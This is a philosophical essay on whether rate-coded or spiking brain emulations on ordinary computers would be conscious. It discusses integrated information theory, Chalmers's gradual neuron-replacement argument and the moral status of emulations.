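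*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out the current version of the theory, allows candidates ranging in size from brain regions to atoms and in duration from minutes to microseconds. Marshall and colleagues did their calculations on small simulated systems. The theory thus provides a procedure for deciding between rates and spike timing, but nobody can yet carry it out on a real brain.

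### Simulations on conventional computers

According to integrated information theory, what matters on an ordinary computer is the causal power of the physical machine, not that of the neurons or rates in its program, so this question about grain doesn't arise there in the same way.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates a brain down to its synapses. They conclude that it would not share the brain's consciousness, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space around itself. The physical computer has causal power of its own, but they suspect that it would break up into many tiny systems with little integrated information, because each part of a digital circuit is connected to only a few others.

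*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tests this conclusion by analysing small circuits. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes one case in which a simple computer of 117 logic gates simulates a system of four gates. The four gates form an integrated whole. The computer does everything they do, but its integrated information as a whole is zero. Some of its parts have small cause-effect structures, which stay the same whatever system it simulates.

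If this extends to large computers, a program that calculated every spike to the microsecond would do no better than one that updated average rates ten times a second. Simulating reentry wouldn't help either. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that simulating recursion on a serial computer doesn't reproduce the brain's cause-effect structure. Findlay and colleagues are careful about the step from small circuits to brains, writing that a computer could "possibly" simulate our neurons without having our experience.

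*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are, so the objection is not to silicon itself. An engineer could give each neuronal group its own circuit and connect the circuits in both directions with physical wires. The choice between rates and spikes would then matter again, because circuits that exchange steady voltages might have a different causal structure from circuits that exchange pulses.

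Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation could be conscious if its own physical workings realized the right organization. They conclude that a critic has to identify a structure the simulation lacks. Findlay and colleagues identify one, so the dispute is about whether consciousness depends on it. Under integrated information theory, when systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information can be conscious. Even if simulated units influence one another through their registers, smaller parts of the hardware can exclude them. Kanai and Ma's definition has no such rule, so the organization of the simulated units can exist alongside that of the hardware.

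The two 1998 principles don't include this rule of exclusion either, so someone can accept the dynamic core hypothesis and reject the later theory's conclusion about computers.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in the 1990s that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded along the way, the person would still sincerely report bright colours while hardly seeing any, and would be badly wrong about their own experience but not otherwise confused. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that the experience would probably remain.

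Chalmers's argument requires a grain fine enough to preserve behaviour, which need not be the level of individual spikes. Suppose a surgeon replaces a group of 100 neurons with a device that measures the rate of incoming spikes, calculates how fast the group would have fired, and sends out spikes at random times at that rate. If the neighbouring groups respond only to the number of spikes, they carry on as before, and the surgeon can replace them too. If they respond to volleys, as neurons did in the model that Lumer and colleagues jittered, their firing changes. The patient may then behave differently, and the argument no longer applies.

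A device whose rate changed every millisecond could send volleys and would do much better. So the argument supports rate-coded emulations only if their rates change fast enough to preserve each group's effects on the others. It doesn't require spikes, but it can't establish that slowly changing rates are enough.

The more basic reply from supporters of integrated information theory is to accept that reports can stay the same while experience disappears, because they consider the computer with 117 gates a small example of a system that matches another's function but not its experience. Chalmers's argument assumes that such a large and undetectable error is implausible, but they think their theory gives a reason to accept that it can happen.

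Other critics doubt that matching the brain at a single level of detail can be enough. Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that large-scale electrical patterns in the brain may contribute to experience, in addition to the signals cells send one another. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue that biological computation can't be separated into independent levels, because processes within cells and across the whole brain continually shape one another. A network that reproduces only the firing rates of groups of neurons leaves out most of those levels.

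If a finer process affects the behaviour of groups, a modeller can add a variable for it, as Devalle and colleagues did with the average voltage. A rate-coded emulation might need many such variables and still not need to transmit spikes. Adding variables would not be enough if the physical patterns matter in themselves rather than through their effects on other processes. But then simulating spike times wouldn't help either, because simulated electrical fields, like simulated rates, are not real ones.

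### Moral status

Butlin notes in *Consciousness and AI* (2026) that many people think consciousness matters a great deal ethically. Whether a rate-coded emulation has moral claims based on its experiences depends on which of these positions is right.

| Position | Rate-coded emulation on an ordinary computer | Spiking emulation on an ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| A core needs only two-way influence between group rates | Could have a core, if its rates are fast enough | Could have a core |
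| A core needs spike timing that group rates leave out | No core | Could have a core |
| Reentry requires living axons | No core | No core |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious as a whole | Not conscious as a whole |

If two-way influence is enough, causing pain to a rate-coded emulation could be as wrong as causing pain to a person. Playing back a log of its activity would harm nobody, because the recorded units don't affect one another. But running the emulation again from a saved state could repeat any suffering, because its units would interact again.

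Integrated information theory implies nearly the opposite. Any consciousness in the computer would belong to small parts of its hardware and would be much the same whatever program it ran. Emulating someone in agony would be no worse for the computer than running a spreadsheet, even though the emulation would output pleas for the pain to stop.

If a core needs spike timing, the greatest danger may come from cost-cutting. A company could convert a spiking emulation into a cheaper rate-coded one and tune it until friends notice no difference. The conversion would end a conscious life without anyone noticing, and the emulation might sincerely report that it felt fine.

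McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both the biological and functional camps overestimate what the evidence shows, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. An agnostic still has to decide whether to allow the conversion. Keeping a copy of the spiking version would at least let someone restart it if later evidence showed that timing mattered.
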